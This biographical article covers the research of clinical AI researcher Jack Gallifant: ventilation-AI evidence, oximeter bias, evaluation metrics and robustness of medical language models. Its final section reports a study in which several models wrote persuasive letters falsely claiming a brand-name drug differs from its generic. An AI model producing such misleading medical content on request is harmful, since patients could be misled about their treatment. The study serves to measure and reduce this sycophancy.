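# Jack Gallifant: from hospital medicine to clinical AI research

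## Medical training and hospital work in London, to 2023

Jack Gallifant is a British-trained physician who studies how far doctors can rely on artificial intelligence (AI). He worked in London hospitals before moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and then to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and Harvard Medical School. Much of his research tests large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Medical researchers know him for TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline on what papers about these models must disclose. He also publishes with computer scientists. *Gallifant, Jack*, his page in the ML Anthology index of machine-learning papers, lists work from 2025 at ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI, three of the field's main conferences.

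### Training and hospital posts

Little public information is available about his early career. His Harvard Medical School staff biography, *Jack Gallifant*, describes a physician from the UK who helped develop digital tools for the National Health Service (NHS), but it doesn't give dates or name his medical school. He had probably qualified by late 2021, since a King's College London news item from that November, *AI could help clinicians with mechanical ventilation* (2021), calls him "Dr".

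Aggregated career profiles also list a master's degree in human and applied physiology from King's College London. His papers from the period list him at the college's Centre for Human and Applied Physiological Sciences, but that affiliation doesn't confirm the degree. King's also names him as a collaborator of Federico Formenti, a physiologist who continuously measures oxygen in arterial blood during mechanical ventilation, which lets researchers follow gas exchange in the lungs as it happens.

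The same kind of profile lists him as a foundation doctor at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust and an honorary data scientist at Guy's and St Thomas', another London trust. A foundation doctor is in the first two years of practice after medical school and rotates through several departments. These posts are better documented. In a first-person biography on AMiner, a site that compiles academic profiles, Gallifant writes that he worked at Imperial's trust and was still an honorary researcher in the intensive care unit at Guy's and St Thomas' after joining MIT. His addresses on two 2023 papers support his account. He gave the critical care department at Guy's and St Thomas' in April and Imperial's intensive care department in August.

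These sources do not give the start or end dates of either post, or his grade at Imperial. They also do not mention specialist training in critical care, which in Britain takes years beyond the foundation programme. They support describing him only as a qualified doctor who did research in and around intensive care units.

### Why intensive care attracts data scientists

Intensive care units treat a hospital's sickest patients and monitor them almost continuously. The mechanical ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough on their own, produces more data than any other device there, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Mechanical Ventilation: A Transformative Shift in Critical Care* (2024). These data include settings, pressure waveforms, alarms and measurements. Much of what staff record about a patient goes into the electronic health record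 (EHR), which holds coded data such as blood results and free text such as doctors' notes.

A prediction model uses such data to estimate the probability of an outcome. For example, it might use a patient's age, breathing rate, blood results and ventilator settings to estimate the chance that the patient could breathe unaided the next day. Researchers build the model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then test it on different patients, ideally in another hospital. Testing in another hospital, called external validation, matters because a model can rely on patterns that reflect one unit's habits, such as when its doctors order a test, rather than the disease itself.

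They should also check calibration, or whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of an event, about 20 of them should have it. A badly calibrated model may rank patients in the right order but predict twice the true risk for each of them. A doctor who treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold will then treat too many people.

LLMs, by contrast, take in ordinary language and write an answer, so researchers can't evaluate them by calibration alone. They often score and compare LLMs on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as a bank of medical exam questions. Gallifant's later work is largely about what benchmark scores leave out. In London he studied prediction models, the older kind of system, and whether their builders had tested them properly.

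Doctors treating a patient on a ventilator must choose, among other settings, how much pressure to keep in the lungs at the end of each breath. Parts of the lung collapse if the pressure is too low, and too much pressure damages the lung. Peine and colleagues, whose study features in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which choices lead to better results. Their system recommended pressures that appeared to give better oxygenation than standard care while avoiding harmful peaks. They estimated these effects retrospectively from old records, and no patient received the recommended settings.

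### The mechanical ventilation review

*Artificial intelligence for mechanical ventilation* (Gallifant, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assessed how much of the field rested on evidence of that sort. Gallifant was first author of the paper, a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by a fixed plan and grade what they find. His six co-authors included Formenti, the King's physiologist, and Leo Anthony Celi, an MIT researcher he later worked with. The *British Journal of Anaesthesia* published the paper online in November 2021 and in print the following February.

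The team searched three medical databases up to February 2021 and found 1,342 studies, of which 95 applied AI to ventilated patients and met their criteria. They graded how each study was reported against a rubric that incorporated TRIPOD, a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model must disclose. They assessed risk of bias with PROBAST, a set of questions about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. They also wrote to the researchers behind 54 recent studies to ask for data and code.

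| What the reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Retrospective studies from a single centre | 84 of 95 |
| Randomised controlled trials | 1 of 95 |
| Data not available | 85% of studies |
| Code not available | 87% of studies |
| Authors who shared data when asked | 12, from a list of 54 studies |
| Authors who shared code when asked | 10, from the same list |
| High risk of bias | 85 of 95 (89%) |

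The figures on sharing are perhaps the most revealing. Privacy rules can explain why a hospital doesn't share patient data, but they are a much weaker explanation for withholding code, which was shared slightly less often than data. An outsider cannot rerun the analysis without the data and code, so readers had to take the reported accuracy of most of these models on trust.

Under PROBAST, a single weak area is enough to put a whole study at high risk of bias. The 89% figure therefore means that about nine studies in ten had at least one flaw serious enough to make their results doubtful, not that nine models in ten gave wrong answers. The most common problems were in the analysis, which covers such things as small samples, missing data and models tested on the same patients used to develop them. Gallifant and colleagues also described ethnicity and calibration as "frequently under-reported",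 giving counts of 18 and 17 of the 95 studies. The wording is ambiguous, but such low counts make sense only as the number of studies that did report them.

Interpretations of the review differed. In a news item, King's College London said that one technology had reached clinical trials and many others were close to doing so. Luigi Camporota, an intensive care consultant and co-author, was more cautious in the same item, saying that publications had grown exponentially but ventilators still used very little AI. Marshall and Komorowski (2021), in *Is artificial intelligence ready to solve mechanical ventilation?*, an editorial in the same journal as the review, concluded that most of the studies had significant methodological bias and were a long way from deployment. The review's findings support the editorial's conclusion. They came from 84 single-centre retrospective studies and one randomised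 trial, so most of these systems had not yet been shown to work in a second hospital, let alone to help patients.

The review's search ended in early 2021, before LLMs reached hospitals, and it included only published papers, so it could not cover software that companies built but never wrote up. Its main criticism still applied in December 2025, when *Artificial intelligence in ARDS*, an article on a severe form of lung failure, called for prospective validation and trials across several centres.

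### Oxygen readings and the early warning score

The pulse oximeter gives good reason to think that the missing ethnicity data in those 95 studies is more than a paperwork problem. This small clip shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light and can distort the estimate. Measuring saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery is more exact, but it hurts and takes time, so staff rely on the clip. Its readings go into the EHR, and from there into prediction models.

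*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports how often oximeters missed low oxygen levels. This error, called occult hypoxaemia, was defined as an oximeter reading of 90% or more when the arterial saturation was below 90%. It occurred in 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% in those with medium skin and 18.9% in those with dark skin. After adjustment, the odds were about three times as high for dark skin as for light, and moving the threshold to 88% or 92% made little difference. On average, the oximeters agreed acceptably with the blood samples. A study that reported only this average, or that did not record skin tone, would have missed the problem.

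British hospitals also use the oxygen saturation reading to calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), along with breathing rate, any extra oxygen the patient needs, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each scores more points the further it is from normal, and ward staff use the total to decide how soon to call for help. In *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, Holland and Kellett (2023) judged that its ability to predict death within 24 hours was well validated in several settings. On the standard scale, a saturation of 96% or more scores 0 points, 94–95% scores 1, 92–93% scores 2, and 91% or less scores 3.

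A hypothetical patient on a general ward is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), has a pulse of 95 (1 point), needs no extra oxygen, and is otherwise normal, which makes 3 points before oxygen saturation is scored. An accurate oximeter would show 91%, adding 3 points for a total of 6. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review by a clinician and observations at least every hour. If the oximeter reads three percentage points too high, at 94%, oxygen saturation adds only 1 point. The same patient then scores 4, which is in the low-risk band, and the next set of observations may be four to six hours away.

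The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a chart of the consequences drawn by Daniel Martin, a professor who reviewed the evidence for an official inquiry into fairness in medical devices. On the ward, hidden low oxygen means that staff do not step up treatment, the intensive care and outreach teams do not come to see the patient, and the patient is not admitted to intensive care. In intensive care, it delays life-saving treatment.

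A good nurse can call for help when a patient looks ill, whatever the total on the chart. Still, there is evidence that differences in oxygen readings affect care in practice. The Intensive Care Society (2026), reporting on a study of more than 900 critically ill adults in the NHS, said that the differences were small in absolute terms but that patients with darker skin were more likely to have low oxygen missed and care escalated late. Patients with lighter skin were more likely to receive treatment they did not need.

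### Early papers on equity

By 2023 Gallifant was writing about this kind of unequal performance as a policy question. In *Equity should be fundamental to the emergence of innovation*, Gallifant, Nakayama and colleagues (2023) responded to an article by Goodman, Morgan and Hoffmann in the medical journal *JAMA*. Officials had proposed applying Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health care, to clinical algorithms. Goodman, Morgan and Hoffmann warned that this could stifle innovation.

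In their reply, the five authors first pointed out that funders already decide which research happens, so regulators would not be interfering with a previously free field. They then argued that requiring facial recognition to work for everyone before release would not have prevented its invention. That is plausible, but they offered no evidence for it.

Their better example is insulin, which works regardless of a patient's race or sex but reaches patients very unequally because many cannot afford it. Checking a product's design is not enough, because a product can have unfair effects even if nothing in its design is unfair. Gallifant and colleagues wanted healthcare organisations to keep measuring how an algorithm performs for each group after it goes into use, and to share the results with regulators. They also wanted funders to reward work that narrows the gaps.

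They conceded that no algorithm performs equally well for all populations. The disagreement is over how large a gap a regulator who accepts this should tolerate in a tool that helps most patients, and the comment gives no figure.

Four months later, Gallifant, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published a second paper, *A new tool for evaluating health equity in academic journals*, which focused on the people who do the research rather than on algorithms. It proposed a "Diversity Factor" to be used alongside the impact factor, the citation average by which academics rank journals. The Diversity Factor has four elements: the make-up of the datasets, the authors' countries, their gender, and the kind of organisation they work for. The team kept the four separate because a journal could try to optimise a single score.

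They used records from 2000 to August 2022 in OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. In the typical journal, the ratio of female to male authors rose from 0.31 in 2000 to 0.78 in 2021, and the ratio of authors in low- and middle-income countries to those elsewhere rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Eight well-known journals all had lower ratios of women to men in 2021, the highest being 0.43 at the *BMJ*. *JAMA*, also among the eight, had about one author from a low- or middle-income country for every hundred others.

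These are rough measurements. Software guessed each author's gender from a first name and a country, and found a match for 84% of entries. An author's country was taken from their employer's address, so a Kenyan researcher in Boston counted as American. Some of the totals are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 130,721 articles over the whole period, yet more than five million authors from rich countries in 2021 alone. The trend towards more women and more authors from poorer countries is believable, but the exact ratios deserve caution. The analysis left out the make-up of the datasets, which bears most directly on patients, because too few abstracts described the people studied.

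## Research at MIT with Leo Anthony Celi, 2023 to 2024

Around the time of these papers, Gallifant became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology. Leo Anthony Celi, his co-author on the ventilation review, is the laboratory's clinical research director. Gallifant writes in his AMiner biography that his aim at the laboratory is to integrate AI safely into healthcare. He lists his interests as regulation, causal inference (working out what causes an outcome, not just what accompanies it) and running machine-learning systems after release.

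No source gives exact dates for the post. His papers from 2024 list him at MIT, but one from that December lists him at Harvard.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded Gallifant's work. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study he began at MIT, acknowledges two NIH grants to him and Celi. One is from DS-I Africa, a programme for health data science in Africa, and the other is from Bridge2AI, which prepares biomedical data for AI research.

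### The laboratory and its open data

Celi trained as a doctor in the Philippines and treats intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In an undated MIT staff profile, *Leo Anthony Celi*, he explains his research with the case of one patient, who had two mechanical heart valves and was recovering from an infection that had spread to the brain. Blood thinners would stop clots forming on the valves but could make the brain abscesses bleed. The published advice was general, and most of it rested on expert opinion or small trials. The team cautiously restarted the drugs, and four days later an abscess bled massively. Celi wondered what the records of similar patients would have shown.

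His group maintains the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), a database that researchers can use to study such questions. The group removes details that could identify patients and gives free access to researchers who sign a data use agreement. According to the profile, which seems to date from about 2017, more than 2,000 investigators in over 30 countries had access. The laboratory also hosts eICU, a database built with Philips that covers more than two million intensive care patients across the United States.

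The ventilation review criticized researchers for keeping their data private. Open datasets such as MIMIC address that problem, but models developed on MIMIC still need testing at another hospital because all of its patients come from Beth Israel Deaconess.

The laboratory also leads MIT Critical Data, a collaboration with universities, companies and governments around the world. Celi founded Sana, an MIT group that develops health technology for poorer countries. Gallifant's co-authors in this period included researchers in Uganda, Colombia, Brazil and the Philippines.

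### The GPT-4 peer review

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable LLM. It also published a technical report, laid out like an academic paper, and a system card, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. OpenAI hadn't written the report for formal peer review, but software companies were already planning to connect GPT-4 to medical records. Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, which *PLOS Digital Health* published in January 2024. Gallifant was the first of 13 authors.

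They downloaded the report, added line numbers and collected comments from 12 reviewers in six countries. The reviewers' fields included medicine, computer science, law, ethics and public health. Each reviewer worked alone from shared criteria but could comment on anything. The team kept every response.

The reviewers praised the extensive testing and the system card, which no rule required. Their main complaint was about the training data. OpenAI said it had used public material, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies, but withheld further details, citing safety and the "competitive landscape". Outsiders therefore couldn't check which groups of people the data left out. The reviewers also thought OpenAI said too little about the people who rated the model's answers during training. Those ratings shape how the model answers, so the reviewers wanted to know who the raters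 were and what instructions they had.

Other gaps mattered more directly to doctors. GPT-4 gave no estimate of its confidence, so a guess looked the same as a well-founded answer. Many of its test results came from multiple-choice exams, although people mostly ask such models for short written answers. It also changed over time without public version numbers. This is perhaps the most serious objection for medicine, because a hospital could test one version and end up using another.

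The reviewers pointed out that other developers had disclosed more. Google had described the training data and evaluation of its medical model, Med-PaLM, in detail, and the University of Florida and Nvidia had done the same for GatorTron.

On transparency, Gallifant and colleagues wrote that "an Open-first approach must be a default position". They also concluded that "the self-audit of LLMs by the tech industry is not sufficient". Their view of regulation was more accommodating. They wanted a "middle path" that would let companies compete safely, with governments and the public helping to shape it. Specifically, they asked for:

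- clearer information about training data, including data from third parties
- standards for a model's confidence in its answers before anyone uses it in high-risk settings
- monitoring after release
- outside review of industry research
- a framework for accountability, in which the developer sets out its precautions and warns against particular uses.

They argued that a disclaimer might satisfy the law, but that OpenAI owed people more because it could foresee them relying on the answers.

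The reviewers had little access to GPT-4, so they identified gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed rather than faults in how the model treated patients. They also gave no rule for how much a company can publish before it gives away trade secrets or helps people misuse its model.

The review cited the European Union's draft AI Act, which became law in 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary shows outsiders what kinds of sources a developer used, but it doesn't let them examine the data.

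### AUROC and AUPRC

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against the widespread belief that AUROC, a common performance measure, is misleading when a disease is rare and that researchers should use AUPRC instead. Matthew McDermott of Harvard was first author and Gallifant the last of five. The team searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeated this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that had never made it.

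Both measures start from the score a model gives each patient. Doctors choose a threshold and act on everyone who scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of sick people flagged against the share of healthy people flagged, known as the false positive rate (FPR), at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

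AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who are sick, and recall is the share of sick people who are flagged. A perfect ranking again gives 1, but random guessing gives the disease's prevalence, or 0.01 if one person in a hundred has it.

McDermott and colleagues wrote the two measures in a form that makes them easy to compare. Take each sick person's score in turn as the threshold, *t*, and average over all the sick people:

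AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of people who are healthy) × average of [FPR(*t*) ÷ share of people flagged at *t*]

The share of healthy people is the same for every model tested on the same data. The measures differ because one divides by the share of people flagged. A high threshold flags very few people, so this division makes each false positive count for much more.

Suppose 1,002 people take a test and only two, Anna and Ben, have the disease. One healthy person scores above Anna, and 100 healthy people, including that one, score above Ben. With the cutoff at Anna's score, the FPR is 1 in 1,000, and one of the two people flagged is sick, so precision is 0.5. With the cutoff at Ben's score, the FPR is 100 in 1,000, and two of the 102 people flagged are sick, so precision is about 0.02. AUROC is 1 minus the average of the two FPRs, and AUPRC is the average of the two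 precisions.

The table shows what happens if a developer improves the model just enough to move one of them past the healthy person immediately above.

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9495 | 0.2598 |
| Anna moves up one place | 0.9500 | 0.5098 |
| Ben moves up one place | 0.9500 | 0.2599 |

Both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount. Moving Anna raises AUPRC more than 2,000 times as much as moving Ben, although doctors are more likely to miss Ben. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any such neighbouring pair raises AUROC equally, but raises AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher.

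The choice should therefore depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the disease is. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are very costly and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for cancer screening, where a missed case is the worst error. The screening recommendation is weaker, because by their own reasoning screening needs a measure that favours corrections among low-scoring patients, and AUROC treats all corrections alike.

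### Why AUPRC can disadvantage a group

When a disease is common in one group and rare in another, a well-calibrated model gives most people in the second group low scores, because their risk is low. Its ranking errors in that group therefore tend to fall among the low scores, where correcting them hardly changes AUPRC. A developer who picks the version with the best AUPRC will tend to pick the one that ranks the first group better.

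McDermott and colleagues proved an extreme form of this. As the disease becomes vanishingly rare in the second group, the correction that most improves AUPRC almost certainly involves two people from the first. The proof assumes the model is perfectly calibrated for the second group, which real models don't achieve.

They also ran simulations with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. In the more realistic version, a program shuffled the scores slightly, kept the best of 15 attempts and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC made it worse in the 1% group.

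Evidence from real data is weaker. The team trained models on four public datasets, including MIMIC, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed when the groups had similar outcome rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more strongly as the difference in rates grew. The correlation was 0.905, but it is based on only eight comparisons.

### Support and objections

Other researchers reached similar conclusions about rare outcomes. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues used simulations and a case study from biology to defend the curve from which AUROC is calculated. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) cited McDermott's paper in choosing AUROC to evaluate an eye-imaging model.

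Those who prefer AUPRC reply that doctors often act on the cases at the top of the list. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) looked for a heart condition in data with about 471 negative cases for each positive one. It selected models by average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, because a screening tool works from its highest-ranked cases. That is reasonable if a clinic can recall only a few people, but the fairness problem remains if those people come from groups with different rates of disease.

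*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* provides a clinical example. The models used images of tissue to predict HER2 status, which helps doctors choose breast cancer treatment. Their AUROC looked passable at 0.71 to 0.74, but their AUPRC was only 0.41 to 0.45, compared with about 0.21 for guessing. At the default threshold, they found only 7–8% of the positive cases. A lower threshold would catch more cases without changing AUROC or AUPRC, so this result is a better argument for reporting results at the threshold doctors will use than for preferring AUPRC.

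A more basic problem with both AUROC and AUPRC is that they assess how a model ranks patients, not whether its predicted risks are accurate. If a developer divided every cancer risk from a model by 100, neither measure would change, but doctors would wrongly reassure patients in great danger. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend AUROC as a measure of ranking but warn that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. They also criticise AUPRC for ignoring people whom a model correctly identifies as healthy.

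Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that both measures suit decisions with a fixed quota, such as allocating a limited number of intensive care beds. In most medical decisions, treating one patient doesn't rule out treating the next. For these, they prefer to measure the harm from errors over the range of thresholds that doctors might plausibly use. In their breast cancer example, guidelines put the threshold for preventive treatment between 1.66% and 3% risk. A model with an AUROC of 0.591 did better in that range than one with 0.606, so choosing by AUROC would have picked the model that did worse there.

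*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both measures, which is a sensible minimum. McDermott and colleagues do not object to this, since their advice is about which measure to use when choosing between models.

### ACES and Multi-OphthaLingua

Two teams can't compare scores if they have counted different patients. Researchers who tried to rebuild the patient groups described in studies of an earlier version of MIMIC failed more than half the time, often because the papers left out essential details. In *ACES*, Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) described a free tool they had built to solve this problem, and they presented it at ICLR in 2025. Gallifant was the second of four authors, after Justin Xu of Oxford.

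ACES users define a study in a short file with two parts. One part lists how a hospital records events such as admission, discharge and death. The other sets out the study's rules, which can stay the same at every hospital. For example, a study predicting deaths in hospital might use everything recorded up to 24 hours after admission, exclude patients who leave or die within 48 hours, and note whether each remaining patient is discharged or dies. A second hospital can run the same study by changing only the event codes, so neither hospital has to share patient data.

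In a test on part of MIMIC with 47,954 patients, ACES extracted the groups for nine studies in about three to six minutes each. That shows the tool is practical, though some runs needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Hospital staff still have to check whether their codes mean the same thing as another hospital's, and ACES can't yet process doctors' notes.

*Multi-OphthaLingua* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes up the GPT-4 reviewers' concern about whom a model serves. It introduced a benchmark of 1,184 eye-care questions in seven languages and was presented at AAAI in 2025. Gallifant was eighth of 17 authors. Eye specialists wrote the questions in Portuguese, drawing on Brazilian board exams, and translated them by hand. Because the questions match across languages, a difference in scores can't come from one language having harder questions.

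GPT-4 answered 63.4% of the questions correctly in English but only 50.6% in Hindi. The team then built a system that translates each question into English, looks up medical sources and checks whether they are useful. This raised the scores to 72.2% in English and 68.4% in Hindi, cutting the gap from 12.8 points to 3.8. The exact improvement is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives GPT-4's original English score as 66.4%. The test also used multiple-choice questions, the format that Gallifant and his fellow reviewers had criticised in OpenAI's report, so it can't show how well a model would advise a Hindi-speaking patient.

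## Testing medical language models with Danielle Bitterman's group, from 2024

Gallifant had moved to Mass General Brigham by September 2024, when Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of a study he had worked on. The study lists him at the hospital group's Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Program, where Danielle Bitterman is a faculty member. She is a radiation oncologist (a doctor who treats cancer with radiation) and an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School.

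Bitterman joined a language-processing laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital in 2018, during her specialist training. In *What Will It Take to Translate AI Research into Clinical Advances?* (2025), she recalls colleagues asking why she didn't leave computer science to the engineers. She later set up her own group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Her biography for the World Medical Innovation Forum lists her interests as extracting information from EHRs, evaluating what LLMs know about medicine, and studying AI in clinics.

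In her essay, Bitterman argues that developers competing on leaderboards produce models that are very good at exam questions, and that nobody knows how far this skill carries over to patients. Her group had found that ChatGPT almost always recommended at least one correct part of a cancer treatment, but a third of its responses also included an inappropriate one.

Three of Bitterman's collaborators have co-authored more than one of Gallifant's papers. Shan Chen, who works at Harvard, Mass General Brigham and Boston Children's, was joint first author with him on two of the studies below. Hugo Aerts works at Harvard, Mass General Brigham and Maastricht University, and Thomas Hartvigsen is a data scientist at the University of Virginia. Chen and Gallifant are also listed first and second in the ML Anthology's entry for *Cross-Care*, a 2024 paper on how training text biases what models say about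 health.

### RABBITS

Medical benchmarks mostly refer to a drug by the name of its active ingredient, or generic name (ibuprofen), while patients often use a brand name (Advil). RABBITS, the dataset behind the drug-name study that Gallifant began at MIT, tests whether a model still answers a question correctly when only the drug's name changes. This measures robustness, or how little a model's performance varies when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

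Building the dataset took a lot of medical judgement. Gallifant and colleagues started from RxNorm, a US government catalogue of drug names, which linked 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brands. Chen and Gallifant removed names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". A program then swapped the names in exam questions, but Gallifant and Bitterman found that many of the new questions made no sense. Some gave an intravenous drug the brand name of a cream, and others named a veterinary product. The team used GPT-4o to filter out more unsuitable brands, and Gallifant chose one brand for each remaining drug, which left 525 pairs of generic and brand names. He and Bitterman checked the new questions again and discarded any that were still ambiguous.

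They kept 378 of 1,271 questions from MedQA, which draws on US licensing exams, and 348 of 4,180 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. Almost all the swaps replaced a generic name with a brand name, so the team reported results only for those swaps. Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average.

| Model | MedQA, generic to brand | MedMCQA, generic to brand | Average change (points) |
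|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5% to 53.4% | 72.4% to 60.3% | −8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% to 72.8% | 78.2% to 66.7% | −6.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% to 83.3% | 86.5% to 79.9% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% to 88.4% | 90.5% to 86.5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.3% to 96.0% | 98.3% to 97.7% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6% to 73.0% | 68.1% to 73.9% | +4.1 |

Llama-3-70B's average over the two benchmarks fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. But the larger models matched brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy in a multiple-choice test, so they had not simply failed to learn the brands.

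Llama-3-70B got 40 fewer questions right with brand names on MedMCQA and nine fewer on MedQA. GPT-4o got 14 and seven fewer. The published scores have no margins of error, so it's unclear how much of these falls could be chance. The consistency across models is more convincing than any single result, since every open-source model with at least seven billion parameters did worse with brand names. The commercial models' scores need more caution, because GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both stronger models, and the paper doesn't explain why.

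### Does memorisation explain the fall?

Gallifant and colleagues suspected data contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions had appeared in a model's training text, which can inflate the model's score. They split each question into eight-word sequences and searched for them in Dolma, an open collection of training text. They reported contamination of 99.21% for the MedQA test set and 34.13% for MedMCQA.

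Scores fell more on MedMCQA than on MedQA, the opposite of what would be expected if models had memorised the exact wording. The team thought contamination probably explained this too. Presumably a model that has seen a question many times can still recognise it after one name changes, but must rely on what it has learned about the drug when the question is unfamiliar. The team supported the contamination explanation with a test of OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma. Its score fell by three points on MedMCQA but did not fall on MedQA.

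The OLMo result is weak evidence. The model scored 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so its score could drop only about six points before reaching chance. The contamination figures may also be too high, because exam questions share many stock phrases. If one matching sequence was enough to count a question as contaminated, some questions could have been counted even though Dolma did not contain them.

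Other explanations are plausible. MedQA questions usually describe a patient at length, but many MedMCQA questions are a single line, so swapping a drug name in MedMCQA removes a larger share of the clues. Brand names are also much rarer than generic names in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A brand name might appear often enough for a model to match it to its generic name but not often enough for the model to connect it with side effects and doses.

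The matching test was also easy because the answer was among the options. *TxAgent* (2025) gave models a description of a drug, including its uses and how it works, and asked them to name it. GPT-4o named 55.8% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B named 23.6%. A model could therefore score above 97% at matching names with incomplete knowledge of the drugs themselves.

Comparing questions within MedMCQA would separate these explanations better, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. If contamination protects a model from name changes, its score should fall less on the third of the questions that were found in Dolma than on the rest.

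The best evidence that benchmark scores were inflated comes from models that other developers had trained further for medicine. One version of Llama-3-8B scored 85% on the original questions, against 60% for the standard model. With brand names, its score fell 15 points to 70%, while the standard model's fell seven points to 53%. Much of the improvement was therefore real, but part of it depended on the familiar wording.

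Gallifant and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was small and covered only drug names. They had searched several text collections as a stand-in for the internet, but noted that none of the models they tested was known to have been trained on those collections. They withheld the full set of altered questions so that it would not also end up in training data, and offered a public leaderboard instead.

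### Cancer drugs

Gallifant and Bitterman then worked on a follow-up on cancer drugs, which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4o again matched names well, with 97.4% accuracy for brand names and 94.7% for generic ones. But GPT-3.5 was more likely to associate brand names with being effective (an odds ratio of 1.43) and free of side effects (1.76). Generic names scored higher in a sentiment test on the same model, so the study doesn't show a consistent preference for brands.

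Results on the clinical tasks were less clear. On 1,000 invented patient cases, all three models detected fewer than 26% of drug interactions. The type of drug name made no significant difference, but one would have been hard to see with accuracy that low. The models also varied in how consistently they diagnosed immune-related adverse events (irAEs), which is harm to a patient's own organs from cancer drugs that remove restraints on the immune system. Gallifant later worked on an AI system to find these events in hospital records.

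### The sycophancy study

A model that can match two names may still write nonsense about them if a user asks it to. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. Gallifant was eighth of nine authors, and Bitterman was last.

The team chose 50 drugs from the RABBITS list, ranging from very common to fairly rare. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request is illogical because the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and Llama-3-8B did so in 47. Llama-3-70B rejected the most requests, but only 21 of the 50.

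Chen and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user even when it has the knowledge to see that the user is wrong. Their evidence for that knowledge came from the earlier matching test, and it is weaker for Llama-3-8B because the smaller models did worse on that test. The letter-writing task may also have measured obedience to instructions more than deference to a mistaken belief. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests for sycophancy more directly in some trials. It asks a model a medical question, challenges the correct answer with a false claim, and counts a reversal as sycophancy.

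Telling the models that they could refuse helped, as did telling them to recall how the brand and generic names were related. With permission to refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. With both hints, each rejected 47 (94%) and explained the error correctly. Llama-3-8B's improvement was less useful because it mostly refused without giving the right reason. The team pointed out that the recall hint is hard to use in practice because someone has to know in advance which fact the user has got wrong.

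They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 illogical requests paired with good refusals written by larger GPT models. On 100 requests about cancer drugs outside the training set, GPT-4o-mini went from rejecting 12% to rejecting all of them, and gave the correct reason in 79%. Llama-3-8B went from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. The improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names. The team put the computing cost for Llama at under $10.

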